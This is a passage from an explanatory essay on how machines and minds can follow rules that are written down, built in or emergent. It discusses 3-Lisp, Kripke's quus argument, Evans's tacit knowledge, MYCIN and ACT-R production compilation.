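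Brian Cantwell Smith, the second author of that draft, had designed a language, 3-Lisp, that seems to avoid this stopping point. He introduced it in his doctoral thesis, *Procedural Reflection in Programming Languages* (1982). A 3-Lisp program can inspect and change the way the computer is running it. To make this possible, Smith wrote the interpreter for 3-Lisp in 3-Lisp. This interpreter is an ordinary program, so it needs an interpreter too, which is another copy of the same program. The result is an infinite tower of explicit interpreters, each run by another.

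Such a tower could not work with written interpreters alone. Suppose a program contains the expression (+ 2 2). The written interpreter identifies "+" as a primitive operation, one that the language doesn't define in terms of others. It handles a primitive by performing the same operation itself, so it must also evaluate 2 + 2. That addition passes to the interpreter above, which handles it in the same way. Since no level contains instructions for adding, the addition would pass up the tower for ever.

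Xerox PARC's *3-LISP Reference Manual* (1982) acknowledges that the written interpreter doesn't explain how 3-Lisp can be finite. Des Rivières explained how to build it. Most programs never interfere with their interpreter, so nearly every level of the tower only runs the standard interpreter's code. A real processor, which he called G, can skip these "boring" levels and run the user's program directly. If the program changes how its interpreter works, one written interpreter has to run between the program and G. If the program also changes the interpreter's interpreter, two are needed. In the simplest version, G restarts the whole computation with one more level whenever another is needed.

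A user can therefore examine and replace the rules at any level, but G always runs the topmost level in use. Des Rivières and Smith worked out how few parts of the interpreter have to be compiled (translated into machine code in advance). They list three main procedures and four smaller ones inside them. Compiled code is still a program, so a processor chip has to run it.

3-Lisp also shows that a machine can contain a description of a rule without reading that description to follow the rule. G behaves exactly as the written interpreter specifies, but it normally runs without reading that interpreter. In the same way, a computer could store a complete diagram of its own circuits. A machine could have descriptions of all its rules, but the regress prevents it from following every rule by reading its description.

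### How much has to be built in?

Very little has to be built in if the rest can be written down. Claude Shannon showed in *A Universal Turing Machine with Two Internal States* (1956) that a universal machine needs only two states if it can use enough symbols, and that one state is never enough. In 1962 Marvin Minsky described a universal machine with seven states and four symbols, so its table has 28 entries. Yurii Rogozhin later found one with four states and six symbols that uses only 22 of its 24 possible entries.

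But programs for these machines are long and obscure. Before Minsky's machine can run another machine's program, someone must translate that program into a system that repeatedly deletes symbols from the front of a string and adds others at the end. In 2007 Alex Smith, then a student, argued that a machine with two states and three symbols is universal. His proof requires an endless, non-repeating pattern on the tape before the machine starts, and critics objected that the pattern might do some of the computing. This makes it hard to say how little is built into a machine without also saying what may already be on its tape.

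Programmers have designed a practical machine that needs only one kind of instruction, which consists of three addresses. The processor subtracts the number at the first address from the number at the second and stores the result at the second. If the result is zero or less, it goes to the instruction at the third address. Otherwise it goes to the next instruction in order. With enough memory, this machine can compute anything an ordinary computer can. The processor still has to fetch each instruction, subtract, test the result and move on, and no program can do these things for it.

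In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing discussed making a "child machine" and educating it. The machine could be as simple as possible, or it could have a complete system of logical inference built in, with a store mainly for definitions and propositions. In the second design, the machine would mark the status of each proposition, for example as a well-established fact, a conjecture or something an authority had said. Some propositions would be imperatives, and the machine would be built to act on these as soon as it classed them as well established.

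In Turing's example, a teacher says "Do your homework now", and the machine records as a fact that the teacher said this. If the machine also has the proposition that everything the teacher says is true, it can infer the imperative "Do your homework now" and class it as well established. It then starts the homework automatically.

The tortoise would not have drawn the conclusion here, and even if someone had put it in the tortoise's notebook, the tortoise might still not have done the homework. Ryle described the second failure in himself. He often persuaded himself to smoke less, and found that he was filling and lighting his pipe while he agreed with the argument. Turing's machine can't fail in this way unless it breaks down, because classing an imperative as well established triggers the action. It needs no further imperative such as "obey well-established imperatives".

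In a footnote, Turing corrected the phrase "built in" to "programmed in", because the child machine would itself be a program on a digital computer. Its rules of inference would then be instructions that the computer reads, although the child machine has no proposition that states them. A rule can therefore be built in at one level and written down at the level that runs it.

### What the regress proves

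The regress proves that every working device has at least one implicit rule, but not that the same rule must be implicit in every device. The machine with the "whenever" line had its rule of detachment written down, and a designer could write down that machine's interpreter too, if something else ran it. How much is written down is mostly a question of engineering or, for people and animals, of biology.

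This limits how far the regress argument supports Fodor. In *The Language of Thought*, he proposed that people learn an English word by forming hypotheses about its meaning in an inner language. Critics asked how people understand the inner language. Fodor answered that they don't have to learn it because it is innate, like the machine language a computer is built to use. Tanney asks why the explanation couldn't stop one step earlier, with people who are built to pick up English through training and practice. Fodor replied that English is learned, so we need to explain how, but she objects that this assumes the explanation must involve an inner language. The regress argument can't decide between the two accounts, because both stop at something built in. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Laurence and Margolis defend Fodor by pointing out that an inner language would explain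 other things besides how people learn English. If so, the case for it depends on how well it explains those.

The regress also gives no reason to think that a machine believes its built-in rules. The tortoise accepts conditionals like "if p and (if p then q), then q" but never draws the conclusion, while the machine with the detaching routine draws the conclusion with no such sentence in its store. A machine can therefore accept the conditional without being able to detach, and vice versa. Anyone who says that the detaching machine believes the conditional needs a reason besides the fact that it detaches.

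Ryle had a similar objection to the word "implicit". Some philosophers said that a skilful chess player who had never heard a maxim of strategy still knew it implicitly. Ryle called this a "shuffle" because they assumed that skill must be knowledge of truths, then made excuses when the player lacked that knowledge. Even a player who knew the maxim might play stupidly. Calling a device's rule implicit is similarly misleading if it suggests that the device has a belief that is hard to find.

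### Kripke's objection

The argument so far has assumed that there is a fact about which rule a mechanism carries out. Saul Kripke questioned this in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). He imagined someone who has never added numbers as large as 57. He then defined a function, "quus", that gives the same result as "plus" when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. The person's past calculations fit both functions, so Kripke asked what makes it true that they meant "plus".

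Kripke rejected the view that a person is like an adding machine, whose construction settles what it computes. He argued that a real machine is finite, so it can only take numbers up to a certain size, and infinitely many functions agree with addition up to that size but differ beyond it. A machine can also break, since gears slip and wires melt. Calling a wrong answer a malfunction requires knowing what the machine was supposed to compute, and Kripke thought this depended on its designer's intentions and not on the machine alone.

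A small circuit illustrates both problems. Suppose it adds numbers from 0 to 255 and stores the answer in eight binary digits. Given 200 and 100, it produces 44, because it loses the part of the answer that needs a ninth digit. One engineer says the circuit adds but fails when the total is too large. Another says it adds and correctly subtracts 256 whenever the total goes over 255. The two engineers agree about every output and every wire. If the chip overheats and gives 5 for 2 + 2, a third person could say it is correctly following a rule that depends on the temperature.

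Some philosophers reply that a machine's structure rules out many of the strange rules. The circuit has eight nearly identical stages, each of which adds two digits and passes on a carry. To compute quus, it would need an extra part that responds to numbers of 57 or more, and it has none. Edward Stabler argued in *Kripke on Functionalism and Automata* (1987) that a machine computes a function with infinitely many inputs if, working normally for long enough, it would give the right outputs. On his view, this account isn't circular. An engineer could, for instance, define normal working by voltage and temperature without mentioning addition, which excludes the rule about overheating. This may not settle the dispute between the two engineers. Adding a ninth stage would make the circuit give 300 for 200 + 100, but they could disagree about whether it was still the same machine.

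Another reply appeals to purpose. Ruth Millikan argued in *Truth Rules, Hoverflies, and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox* (1990) that evolution can give an organism's mechanisms a purpose, and so a standard for what counts as a mistake, even if the organism has never represented the rule. A computer's designers can supply a standard more directly. Kripke could accept this for computers, since he himself said that the designer's intentions matter, but he would add that it doesn't help explain what the designers meant by "plus".

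Kripke's objection doesn't defeat the regress argument, because the circuit produces 44 without reading an instruction for doing so, whichever engineer describes it correctly. The objection matters more to anyone who wants to attribute a belief to a machine on the basis of a built-in rule. They have to say which rule is built in, and the answer may depend on the machine's history as well as its wiring. Writing the rule down doesn't avoid the difficulty, because the line "add the two numbers" gives 300 on one interpreter and 44 on another, and Kripke's question then applies to the interpreter.

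## How can one tell a written rule from a built-in or an emergent one?

Anyone who can read a machine's code has a good chance of finding its written rules, but nobody can read the code of an English speaker, if there is any. Noam Chomsky and other linguists have nevertheless proposed that speakers represent a grammar in their minds and use it to talk and understand. Stabler (1983), in *How Are Grammars Represented?*, argued that the evidence did not support this proposal if it meant that the grammar controls speech as a program controls a computer. In his doctoral thesis, *Issues in the Foundations of Cognitive Psychology* (1981), he had already worked out what such control involves and separated three claims that people might be making when they say that a device follows a program.

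### Three claims about an adding machine

One of Stabler's examples is a program that adds two numbers by counting. If the second number is 0, it stops, and the first number is the answer. Otherwise it adds 1 to the first number, subtracts 1 from the second, and tests again. Given 2 and 3, it goes through the pairs (2, 3), (3, 2), (4, 1) and (5, 0), so the answer is 5.

The weakest claim about an adding device is that it computes a function, meaning only that it ends up with the sum. A stronger claim is that it does so by a particular procedure. A device that adds by counting has to go through the intermediate pairs of numbers in order, whereas a circuit that adds digit by digit and carries does not. The strongest claim is that the device contains a representation of the procedure and that this representation controls the device. At each step a control mechanism selects a stored instruction,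 and that instruction causes the device's next change. In an ordinary computer, a small memory called the program counter selects the next instruction by holding its address.

A device can count without any stored instructions. An engineer could build one electronic box that adds 1, another that subtracts 1 and another that tests for 0, and cable them together in a loop. To compute 2 + 3, the signal goes round the loop three times. The device follows the procedure because of its cabling, and nothing in it states the procedure. Stabler argued that any program a device can run from stored instructions could also be run by another device because of its construction alone.

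Stabler also pointed out that the two weaker claims are easy to satisfy. As Mars moves away from the sun, its distance and the sun's pull on it change together as Newton's law requires. An astronomer who could measure both precisely enough could use the planet to calculate solutions to the law, though Stabler called this wildly impractical. By his definitions, Mars and the sun therefore compute a program, even though nobody thinks the planet's motion depends on a written copy of the law.

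Altering something inside a machine and seeing its behaviour change isn't enough to show that the machine contains a written rule. Stabler argued that data can influence a machine as much as instructions do, but that an instruction takes effect because a control state has selected it. In the cabled adder, the voltage that stands for 3 makes the signal go round three times. On this account the voltage doesn't count as an instruction to "add 3", because nothing in the description of the adder supplies a control state that selects it.

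Chomsky's main argument was that speakers represent and use the rules of a grammar, because this best explains why their judgements conform to those rules. Stabler granted, for the sake of argument, that speakers carry out a procedure that includes the rules. But a brain wired to carry out that procedure would produce the same judgements with no grammar written in it.

Some psychologists thought that linguists had found better evidence in constraints on the form of grammatical rules, since only something written down has a form. Stabler replied that linguists could state these constraints without implying anything about how the rules are written. Suppose that in every language one group of rules applies before another. A linguist can put a "C" in front of each rule in the first group and say that rules with a "C" go first. But it is just as accurate to say that certain operations come before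 others.

Learning looks like more promising evidence of written rules. If children choose a grammar by testing several against what they hear, they must represent the candidates somehow. But Chomsky later suggested that children start with a core grammar and only choose its settings, which doesn't so obviously require a written grammar.

Pereplyotchik (2011), in *Psychological and Computational Models of Language Comprehension*, defends a modified version of the claim that speakers represent syntactic rules. Part of his case is behavioural and neurophysiological evidence that people construct representations of the syntax of the sentences they hear. This is good evidence for data structures, but it does not by itself show that the rules for building them are written down, because a hard-wired mechanism can also build data structures.

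### Evans's hundred sentences

The philosopher Gareth Evans looked for a different kind of evidence in *Semantic Theory and Tacit Knowledge* (1981). He imagined a language with ten names and ten predicates. Every sentence consists of one predicate and one name, so the language has a hundred sentences. The name *a* stands for John and *b* for Harry, while *F* means "is bald" and *G* means "is happy", so *Fa* means that John is bald.

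Suppose Ann has learned the language like a phrasebook, with a separate disposition to understand each of the hundred sentences, while Ben has one state for each word and puts the words together. They understand the same sentences in the same way, so talking to them in this language would not reveal any difference.

If we teach them a new name, *k*, for Mary, Ben immediately understands ten new sentences, but Ann has to learn each of the ten. If Ben forgets what *a* stands for, he stops understanding all ten sentences about John. If an injury destroys his states for both *a* and *F*, he stops understanding nineteen sentences. Ann can lose *Fa* and still understand the other ninety-nine sentences.

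A linguist could describe the language with a hundred axioms, one for each sentence, or with an axiom for each word and another for combining them. Each sentence has the same meaning under both theories. Evans thought the theories still differ in what they imply about a speaker's tacit knowledge, which guides the speaker's understanding even if the speaker can't state it. The hundred-axiom theory is true of Ann, and the shorter one is true of Ben.

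Patterns of loss can mislead, though. Ann's ten dispositions for sentences about John might lie next to one another in her brain, so that a small stroke destroys them all. Martin Davies avoided this problem in *Tacit Knowledge and Semantic Theory* (1987) by defining tacit knowledge in terms of common causes. A speaker tacitly knows an axiom if a single state helps to cause their understanding of every sentence whose meaning depends on that axiom. Ben has such a state for *a*, but Ann does not, because her understanding of each sentence has a separate cause, even if one stroke could destroy all ten.

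Davies also asked in his subtitle whether "a five per cent difference" could matter. He was comparing the theory with 21 axioms to one with 20, which has no separate axiom for combining words because each predicate's axiom includes the rule for combining it with a name. Suppose a speaker discovers that everyone else uses these sentences to talk about the past, so that *Fa* means that John was bald. A speaker with a separate state for combining words could reinterpret all hundred sentences by changing that one state, whereas a speaker whose ten predicate states each include a way of combining would have to change all ten. Even this small difference between theories can therefore correspond to a real difference between speakers.

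Descriptions of this kind specify more than the function a speaker computes, but less than a complete procedure. The vision scientist David Marr distinguished the task a system performs, the algorithm it uses, and the physical parts that carry out the algorithm, as *Marr's Computational Level and Delineating Phenomena* explains. Peacocke (1986), in *Explanation in Computational Psychology*, added a "level 1.5" between the task and the algorithm. A description at this level specifies the information the algorithm draws on. For example, Ben might look up the name before the predicate, while his friend Cal looks up the predicate first. Their algorithms differ, but both draw on the same twenty-one pieces of information, whereas Ann's draws on a hundred.

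### The same test on four adders

The numbers from 0 to 9 also give a hundred pairs to add, so we can ask Evans's question about adding machines. The first adder below is like Ann and looks up each answer in a stored table. The others count, and are more like Ben. The last column gives the number of sums that come out wrong after one small change. In the first adder, we change the stored answer for 2 + 3. In the others, we make the step that should add 1 add 2 instead, so 2 + 3 comes out as 8.

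| Adder | What makes it add 1 | Wrong answers after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Table of sums | nothing, since it doesn't count | 1 |
| Cabled boxes | a box built to add 1 | 90 |
| Interpreted program | a line of text that the interpreter reads | 90 |
| Compiled program with the loop kept | a machine instruction that the processor reads | 90 |

(The ten sums in which the second number is 0 survive, because the machine stops before it reaches the faulty step.)

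The errors show that the other three machines each have a common cause for their sums and that the table has none, but they don't show whether that cause is a box or a line of text, because damage to either has the same effect. Stabler's question about control separates the cabled boxes from the two programs. It can't distinguish a rule that a device has a mechanism for from one that is only a pattern in its behavior, since on his definitions both the cabled adder and the Mars-sun system compute without using a program. To find out whether a rule is written, built in or emergent, one therefore has to examine the errors and also ask about control.

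A compiled program's source code may remain on the disk, but the machine runs only the translated instructions, so those are its written rules. Some compilers can also detect that the loop only adds two numbers, and replace it with one instruction that sends both numbers to the processor's adding circuit. The machine then gives the same answers without counting, so a philosopher who read the source code would attribute to it a procedure that it doesn't follow.

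### Explicit for whom?

In *Styles of Mental Representation* (1983), Dennett defined explicit representation in a way that excludes the unused source text. A system represents information explicitly only if it has a meaningful string in a functionally relevant place and some way of reading it. He contrasted this with two other styles, implicit and tacit. He used "implicit" more narrowly than it is used here, for whatever follows logically from information that the system represents explicitly. Tacit representation is know-how that belongs to the way the system works, as in the adding circuit of a pocket calculator.

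Suppose a machine stores the equations *x* + 0 = *x* and *x* + *y* = (*x* + 1) + (*y* − 1). Anyone who can count can derive 2 + 3 = 5 from them, so the sum is implicit in the machine in Dennett's sense. But the machine may be unable to derive it, like Carroll's tortoise, which accepts its premises without drawing the conclusion. The cabled adder, by contrast, always gets the answer, though it stores neither equation.

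David Kirsh thought that definitions based on a string's location or appearance leave out how much work it takes to use the information. In *When Is Information Explicitly Represented?* (1990), he proposed that information is explicit to the extent that a system can use it readily. The numeral "5" and the phrase "the fifth root of 3,125" refer to the same number, but a reader has to calculate to get the number from the phrase. Most people would need much longer to work out that the seventeenth root of 762,939,453,125 is also 5. How explicit the information is depends on the user as well as the string, because someone who had memorised the powers of 5 would see the answer at once.

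Kirsh used a standard from computer science to define "readily" more exactly. Information is explicit if the system can get at it in constant time, meaning the number of steps doesn't grow with the size of the problem or the amount of information stored. By this standard, the source text of the counting program is explicit for a programmer, who can read it at a glance, but not for the processor, which can't use it until it has been translated. Machine code is usually explicit for the processor but not for the programmer.

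This makes explicitness a matter of degree, which fits how people talk about information better than how they talk about rules. The cabled adder can apply its rule for adding 1 very quickly, but speed alone doesn't mean that it has the rule written down. *Explicitness with psychological ground* (1998) offers a compromise in which explicitness varies by degree but still requires a suitable structure in the system. Such a requirement seems necessary for rules, because otherwise a machine could turn a built-in rule into a written one by running faster.

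Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, instead distinguishes representing a rule from executing it. He imagines a system that diagnoses faulty appliances and has the rule "if the appliance doesn't start, find out if it is plugged in". The rule might be an entry in memory that the system can consult, or it might be an instruction in the system's program, in which case the system checks the plug without representing the rule. If the program runs on a general-purpose computer, the instruction will be in a file, but the interpreter reads that file and the diagnostic system doesn't.

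Applied to the adders, this means that the interpreted program executes the rule for adding 1 without representing it, just as the cabled boxes do. Stabler would say that only the interpreted machine uses a representation of the rule. These accounts are compatible because Stabler is describing the whole device, including the interpreter, while Cummins is describing only the program that runs on it. The choice of description affects which beliefs we attribute to a machine. Cummins would deny that a chess program thinks it should bring its queen out early, even if it stores an instruction to do so, unless it could also use that instruction as a premise and revise it in light of evidence.

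### Information that no string contains

Cummins was mainly interested in information that a system has without any symbol for it. Suppose a program for finding faults in circuits checks the capacitors only after it has verified that the power supply is working. When it reaches the instruction "check the capacitors", it has the information that the power supply is working, although it may not have recorded this anywhere. The order of the instructions makes a record unnecessary. Programmers rely on this all the time, and it fails if someone later moves the instruction earlier.

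Other information depends on the world outside. Cummins imagines directions to his house that use only left and right turns and landmarks such as a parked car. Nobody could work out where he lives from the words alone. One has to follow the directions on the streets or on a good enough map. If the neighbours park somewhere else, the same directions may lead to the bus depot.

The thermostat's rule about wind also depends on a draughty house as well as on the thermostat. Anyone looking for emergent rules therefore has to examine the machine's surroundings too, and the same machine may have an emergent rule in one house but not in another.

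### How sharp is the line between built-in and emergent?

The cabled adder gives the same answer for 2 + 3 as for 3 + 2, though no part of it ensures this. The signal goes round three times in the first case and twice in the second, and the answers agree because of how addition works. So "the order of the numbers makes no difference" is an emergent rule of this machine.

Now suppose an engineer adds a part that puts the larger number first, to save time. Both sums then start from (3, 2). The new part keeps the rule about order true even if the box for adding 1 develops a fault and adds 2. With that fault, the original machine gives 8 for 2 + 3 and 7 for 3 + 2, while the improved machine gives the same wrong answer, 7, for both. This counts against calling the rule emergent, even though the rule was already true without the new part and the part is there for speed.

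The rule is built into the improved machine if a built-in rule needs only some part that keeps it true. If a built-in rule needs a part whose purpose is to carry it out, then whether this rule is built in depends on what the engineer intended, and perhaps on whether someone later keeps the part for a different reason. Kripke's doubt about which rule a mechanism follows raised the same problem about purposes.

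It can also be unclear what counts as a single mechanism. Each stage of the eight-stage adding circuit described earlier passes on a carry. A fault in the last stage affects only large sums, so by Davies's standard the circuit seems to have several states, though an engineer would describe one carrying rule copied eight times. Networks that compute the same function can also differ in how many states they have by this standard.

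The line between built-in and emergent rules is therefore not sharp, though some cases are clear, such as the thermostat's relay on one side and its supposed hatred of wind on the other. For cases in between, saying which part keeps the rule true, and under which changes it stays true, is more informative than insisting on one of the two labels.

### Does a tacit rule add anything?

Someone who accepts everything Evans said about Ann and Ben might still wonder what is gained by calling Ben's state for *a* tacit knowledge that *a* stands for John. The philosopher W. V. Quine had raised a related doubt in *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory* (1970). He distinguished behaviour that merely fits a rule from behaviour guided by a rule that the person knows and can state. Two different grammars may allow the same sentences, so behaviour that fits one also fits the other. Quine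 doubted that it made sense to say that one of them was guiding a speaker who could state neither.

Evans answered that a claim about tacit knowledge predicts not only the hundred meanings but also which of them a speaker will learn together and lose together. He insisted that the dispositions he attributed to speakers were real states that cause their understanding, not just summaries of what they do. This is a good reply to Quine, because two theories that agree about the meaning of every sentence can then make different predictions, and one can turn out to be false.

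Davies's account suggests that we would lose something if we described only the mechanism and left out the knowledge. Ben's neurons may be connected differently from Cal's, and a computer that understood the language in the same way would have no neurons. Yet each would have a single state that contributes to its understanding of every sentence about John. A wiring diagram of Ben's brain would include that state but wouldn't show what he has in common with the others. John wouldn't appear in the diagram either, so we couldn't use it to explain why the state leads Ben to conclusions about John and not about Harry.

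The word "knowledge" is harder to justify. Wright (1986), in *Theory of Meaning a Philosophical Project?*, says the axioms might state things that speakers implicitly believe, or they might describe speakers' dispositions to form beliefs about what sentences mean. On the second view, which Wright associates with Evans, a speaker can have the disposition without believing the axiom.

Evans denied that tacit knowledge of this kind is belief. He compared it with the state of a rat that has learned to avoid a poisoned food. The rat shows what it has learned only by not eating the food. A person who believes that the food is poisonous might avoid it, warn a friend or serve it to an enemy, depending on what else they believe and want. Waights Hickman defends a more generous view in *(Implicit) Knowledge, reasons, and semantic understanding*, that human speakers know semantic facts and principles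 and can use this knowledge in reasoning. That may be right about people, who can often say what a name stands for when asked. But it gives no reason to attribute such knowledge to the cabled adder, whose box for adding 1 is used in ninety of the hundred sums and can't be used for anything else.

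## Which rules have to be written down?

The regress argument shows that some of a machine's rules must be implicit, but not that any must be explicit. Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn took up this question in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), while defending what they called classical machines, which operate on structured symbols. Their opponents, who favoured neural networks, had assumed that a classical machine must have a written rule for whatever it does regularly. Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that an engineer can hard-wire the machine's whole program, as long as the machine never needs to modify or examine it.

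The machine needs explicit symbols for whatever it stores and changes. For example, a program that analyses English sentences has to write down the structure of each sentence, such as which words form the subject, because its later steps operate on that description, but its grammar can be built into the wiring. Fodor and Pylyshyn thought that only experiments could show which rules people represent explicitly, and that the way people acquire abilities was a natural place to look.

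The condition about modifying or examining a program suggests which rules might have to be explicit. People learn rules by being told them, give them up for good reasons, apply them to imaginary cases, cite them to defend their actions, and compare them with other rules. Doing these things seems to require thinking about a rule as well as following it.

### What a stored rule makes possible

Edward Shortliffe and his colleagues wrote the program MYCIN at Stanford in the 1970s to advise doctors on bacterial infections. It stored several hundred if-then rules, which its interpreter read and applied. William Clancey discussed one of them in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (1983): if the patient is under eight, don't prescribe tetracycline.

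A hospital could build the same rule into a medicine cabinet without writing it there in symbols. A nurse enters the patient's date of birth, and a catch locks the tetracycline drawer if the patient is under eight.

Doctors could give MYCIN a new rule in simple English through TEIRESIAS, a program by Randall Davis that translated the rule into the form MYCIN's interpreter used. Adding a rule to the cabinet takes a locksmith, unless its makers have fitted a switch for every rule that anyone might want to add. If a rule can require, exclude or ignore each of twenty facts about a patient, there are 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, possible conditions for locking a single drawer. A language with a word for each fact, plus "and" and "not", can express all of them. But the machine could read a rule in this language, adjust its own mechanism and then erase the text, so the rule would have to be written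 down only while the machine was learning it.

Revising a rule for a reason requires knowing why the rule exists. MYCIN had a rule against giving tetracycline to young children, because the drug binds to growing teeth and can stain them permanently. But as Clancey pointed out, the rule didn't include that reason. A doctor could delete the rule, but MYCIN couldn't work out when to break it, for example when a child has a dangerous infection that no other drug will treat. Doctors do revise such rules when they have a reason to. The American Academy of Pediatrics now accepts short courses of doxycycline, a related drug, at any age, because studies found no staining.

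The cabinet's makers could allow for one reason of this kind by giving it a list of drugs that stain teeth and a catch that locks the drawer of every drug on the list. When a pharmacist takes doxycycline off the list, its drawer opens for young children. The cabinet now behaves differently for a good reason, although only its data has changed. But if dentists found an easy way to remove the stains, editing the list would be the wrong correction, because the drugs would still stain teeth. The connection between staining and locking would need to change instead, and a machine could make that change by reasoning only if it had a symbol for the connection.

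Applying a rule to an imaginary case is easier. To find out what the cabinet would do for a seven-year-old, a nurse can enter an invented date of birth and see whether the catch moves. An engineer could automate this, so that the cabinet runs the trial, reports the result and returns to its previous setting. This requires a symbol for the imaginary patient but not for the rule. But to find out what would happen if the age limit were twelve, the cabinet would need a second, adjustable catch, which wouldn't help with questions about other changes to the rule. A machine with a written copy of the rule can replace 8 with 12 and try the changed rule.

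MYCIN could also print its rules in English. When it prompted the doctor for a fact about the patient, the doctor could type WHY to see the rule it was trying to apply. It generated the English from the same stored rule that the interpreter was using, so a change to the rule also changed the explanation. The cabinet could light up a notice reading "Not for children under eight", but the catch would not depend on the notice, so if a locksmith reset the catch to twelve, the notice would be wrong.

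Finally, rules can conflict. A hospital might also have a rule to use whichever drug kills the bacteria most reliably, and for some six-year-olds that drug is tetracycline. A designer can settle this in advance by making one mechanism override the other. A machine can compare two built-in rules by running both on a thousand invented patients and counting the disagreements, but this won't show which conditions the rules share. TEIRESIAS compared rules by their conditions. If most rules on a subject mentioned the site of the infection and a new one didn't, it would suggest adding that condition.

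Merely following a rule therefore never requires writing it down, and a clever enough mechanism can do a surprising amount more without a written rule. The rule has to be explicit when the machine must take it apart, alter it or reason about it in ways its makers didn't foresee. A rule the machine handles this way is also a data structure, so this agrees with what Fodor and Pylyshyn said about the symbols a machine stores and changes.

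### Pylyshyn's test for what is built in

In *Computation and Cognition* (1984), Pylyshyn proposed a test for which parts of the mind are fixed. He called the fixed part the functional architecture, meaning the basic operations used in all of a person's thinking. If a process changes in a way that makes sense given the person's beliefs and goals, he called it cognitively penetrable and concluded that it isn't part of the architecture.

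The Müller-Lyer illusion is a familiar example of a process that beliefs don't penetrate. Two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads on their ends, even to someone who has measured them. Pylyshyn used the test against a theory of mental images. Stephen Kosslyn and his colleagues had asked people to memorise a map of an island and imagine a speck moving from one place to another. People took longer when the places were further apart, as if they were scanning a picture at a fixed speed. When Pylyshyn asked people to imagine a light going out at one place and coming on at another at the same moment, distance made no difference. He concluded that the first group had been imitating what they knew about moving objects.

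The result of the test depends on how we describe the process. The cabinet with a list stops locking the doxycycline drawer when a pharmacist corrects the list, so "lock the doxycycline drawer for young children" isn't part of its architecture. But "lock every drawer on the list" is part of its architecture, because no entry in the list can change it. The test can therefore show that a process depends on something the machine represents without showing that the machine represents a rule.

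We also can't safely conclude that a process is part of the architecture just because beliefs fail to change it. Many drivers who move to a country where people drive on the other side of the road keep reaching for the gear lever with the wrong hand, although they know where it is. They weren't born with this habit, and may have learned it from an instructor's spoken directions. AI researchers have built systems that turn instructions into habits like this.

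### Facts or procedures?

In the 1970s, AI researchers disagreed about how a program should store what it knows. Declarativists wanted to store facts and use one general procedure to draw conclusions from them, while proceduralists wanted to store knowledge as procedures for doing particular things. Goldstein and Papert took the procedural side in *Artificial Intelligence, Language, and the Study of Knowledge*. They held that intelligence depends more on using large amounts of varied knowledge procedurally than on a few general principles.

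Terry Winograd had written SHRDLU, a well-known procedural program that discussed toy blocks and moved them around in a simulated world. In a series of lectures in Tokyo, Winograd (1974) sketched a representation that would combine features of earlier ones. The next year, in *Frame Representations and the Declarative/Procedural Controversy*, he set out what the declarative and procedural sides each had right.

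He used the example "All Chicago lawyers are clever". A program that stores this as a fact can conclude that a particular Chicago lawyer is clever. It can also conclude that a stupid lawyer isn't from Chicago, or that a stupid person from Chicago isn't a lawyer. A proceduralist would have to write a procedure for each of these uses. Storing the fact is more economical, and it allows uses the programmer hasn't thought of.

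But a program with thousands of facts also needs knowledge of which ones are worth trying, or it will waste time drawing useless conclusions. This knowledge is often specific to a task (for example, "to find out whether someone is clever, first check their job") and is easy to build into a procedure. Winograd thought the dispute was really about how separate the parts of a program's knowledge should be. Separate facts are easy to add and change, but procedures closely adapted to one another can work more efficiently.

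Both sides stored their procedures as text that a computer read, so all these rules were written down for some interpreter. But a program can't use a fact as a premise if the fact is only implicit in the order of its instructions.

### How an instruction becomes a habit

ACT-R is a model of human thinking that John Anderson developed at Carnegie Mellon University. It has a memory for facts and a separate store of if-then rules called productions. A program written in ACT-R can recall its facts, but it can't read its own productions. Productions fire one at a time, and each normally takes 50 milliseconds.

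Suppose we model a trainee pharmacist who has memorised this instruction: "If a prescription is for tetracycline and the child is under eight, phone the doctor." The trainee starts with two general productions:

1. If there is a prescription to check, try to recall an instruction about it.
2. If an instruction has come to mind, do what it says.

If recalling the instruction takes 200 milliseconds, the trainee needs 300 milliseconds to decide to phone the doctor. ACT-R can then merge the two productions and put the content of the instruction into the result: "If the prescription is for tetracycline and the child is under eight, phone the doctor." The new production skips the recall and takes 50 milliseconds. Anderson called this kind of learning knowledge compilation, and in recent versions of ACT-R it is called production compilation.

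The new production doesn't take over immediately. ACT-R chooses between productions by their utility, a number that usually starts at zero for a new production. Each time the trainee repeats the old steps, this number moves a fifth of the remaining distance towards the utility of the first old production. It has covered 59% of the original distance after four repetitions and 89% after ten. Because the choice is partly random, ACT-R sometimes picks the new production before its utility has caught up.

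Compilation saves the trainee a quarter of a second but makes the behaviour less flexible. If the hospital now tells staff to ask the senior pharmacist instead of phoning the doctor, the trainee can memorise this at once, but the compiled production still prompts the trainee to phone. The trainee can avoid the mistake by stopping to recall the new instruction, but this takes the time that compilation had saved. The stored instruction also helps the trainee answer the question "Which prescriptions do I have to phone about?", whereas the production doesn't, because it runs only when such a prescription arrives.

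People show a similar asymmetry. In *Acquisition of Procedural Skills from Examples* (1994), Anderson and Jon Fincham had people learn rules relating the day and time of one sporting event to those of another. Some practised working out the second event from the first, and others did the reverse. Both groups became faster in the direction they had practised than in the other.

The trainee may still remember the original instruction and quote it when someone asks about a phone call. But the instruction no longer produces the call, so the explanation could be out of date, like the notice on the cabinet.

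Soar, a system by John Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom, learns in a related way. When its rules don't settle what to do next, it creates a subgoal of deciding. Here it could recall the instruction and work out that it should phone the doctor. Soar then traces which features of the original situation this result depended on, such as the drug and the child's age, and makes them the conditions of a new rule, called a chunk. It leaves out features that played no part, such as the colour of the form. The next time a similar prescription arrives, the chunk applies and Soar doesn't need the subgoal.

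Chunking can make a system slower, as Milind Tambe, Newell and Rosenbloom showed in 1990, because some chunks have conditions that take a long time to check. A wrong chunk is also hard to remove. Laird's *Recovery from Incorrect Knowledge in Soar* (1988) describes a method that leaves the wrong chunk in place and learns further rules to override it.

These systems make Pylyshyn's test harder to interpret. A newly compiled production stays the same when the trainee's memories change, as expected of architecture, but the trainee learned it from a sentence last week. The production is also a piece of text on the computer that runs ACT-R, so it is written down relative to the software but built in relative to the trainee's thinking.

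### Does reasoning require a belief about one's premises?

In *What Is Inference?* (2014), the philosopher Paul Boghossian proposed the taking condition, under which a person who infers something must take the premises to support the conclusion and must draw the conclusion for that reason. Without some such condition, it is hard to say how inferring a conclusion differs from one thought merely causing another.

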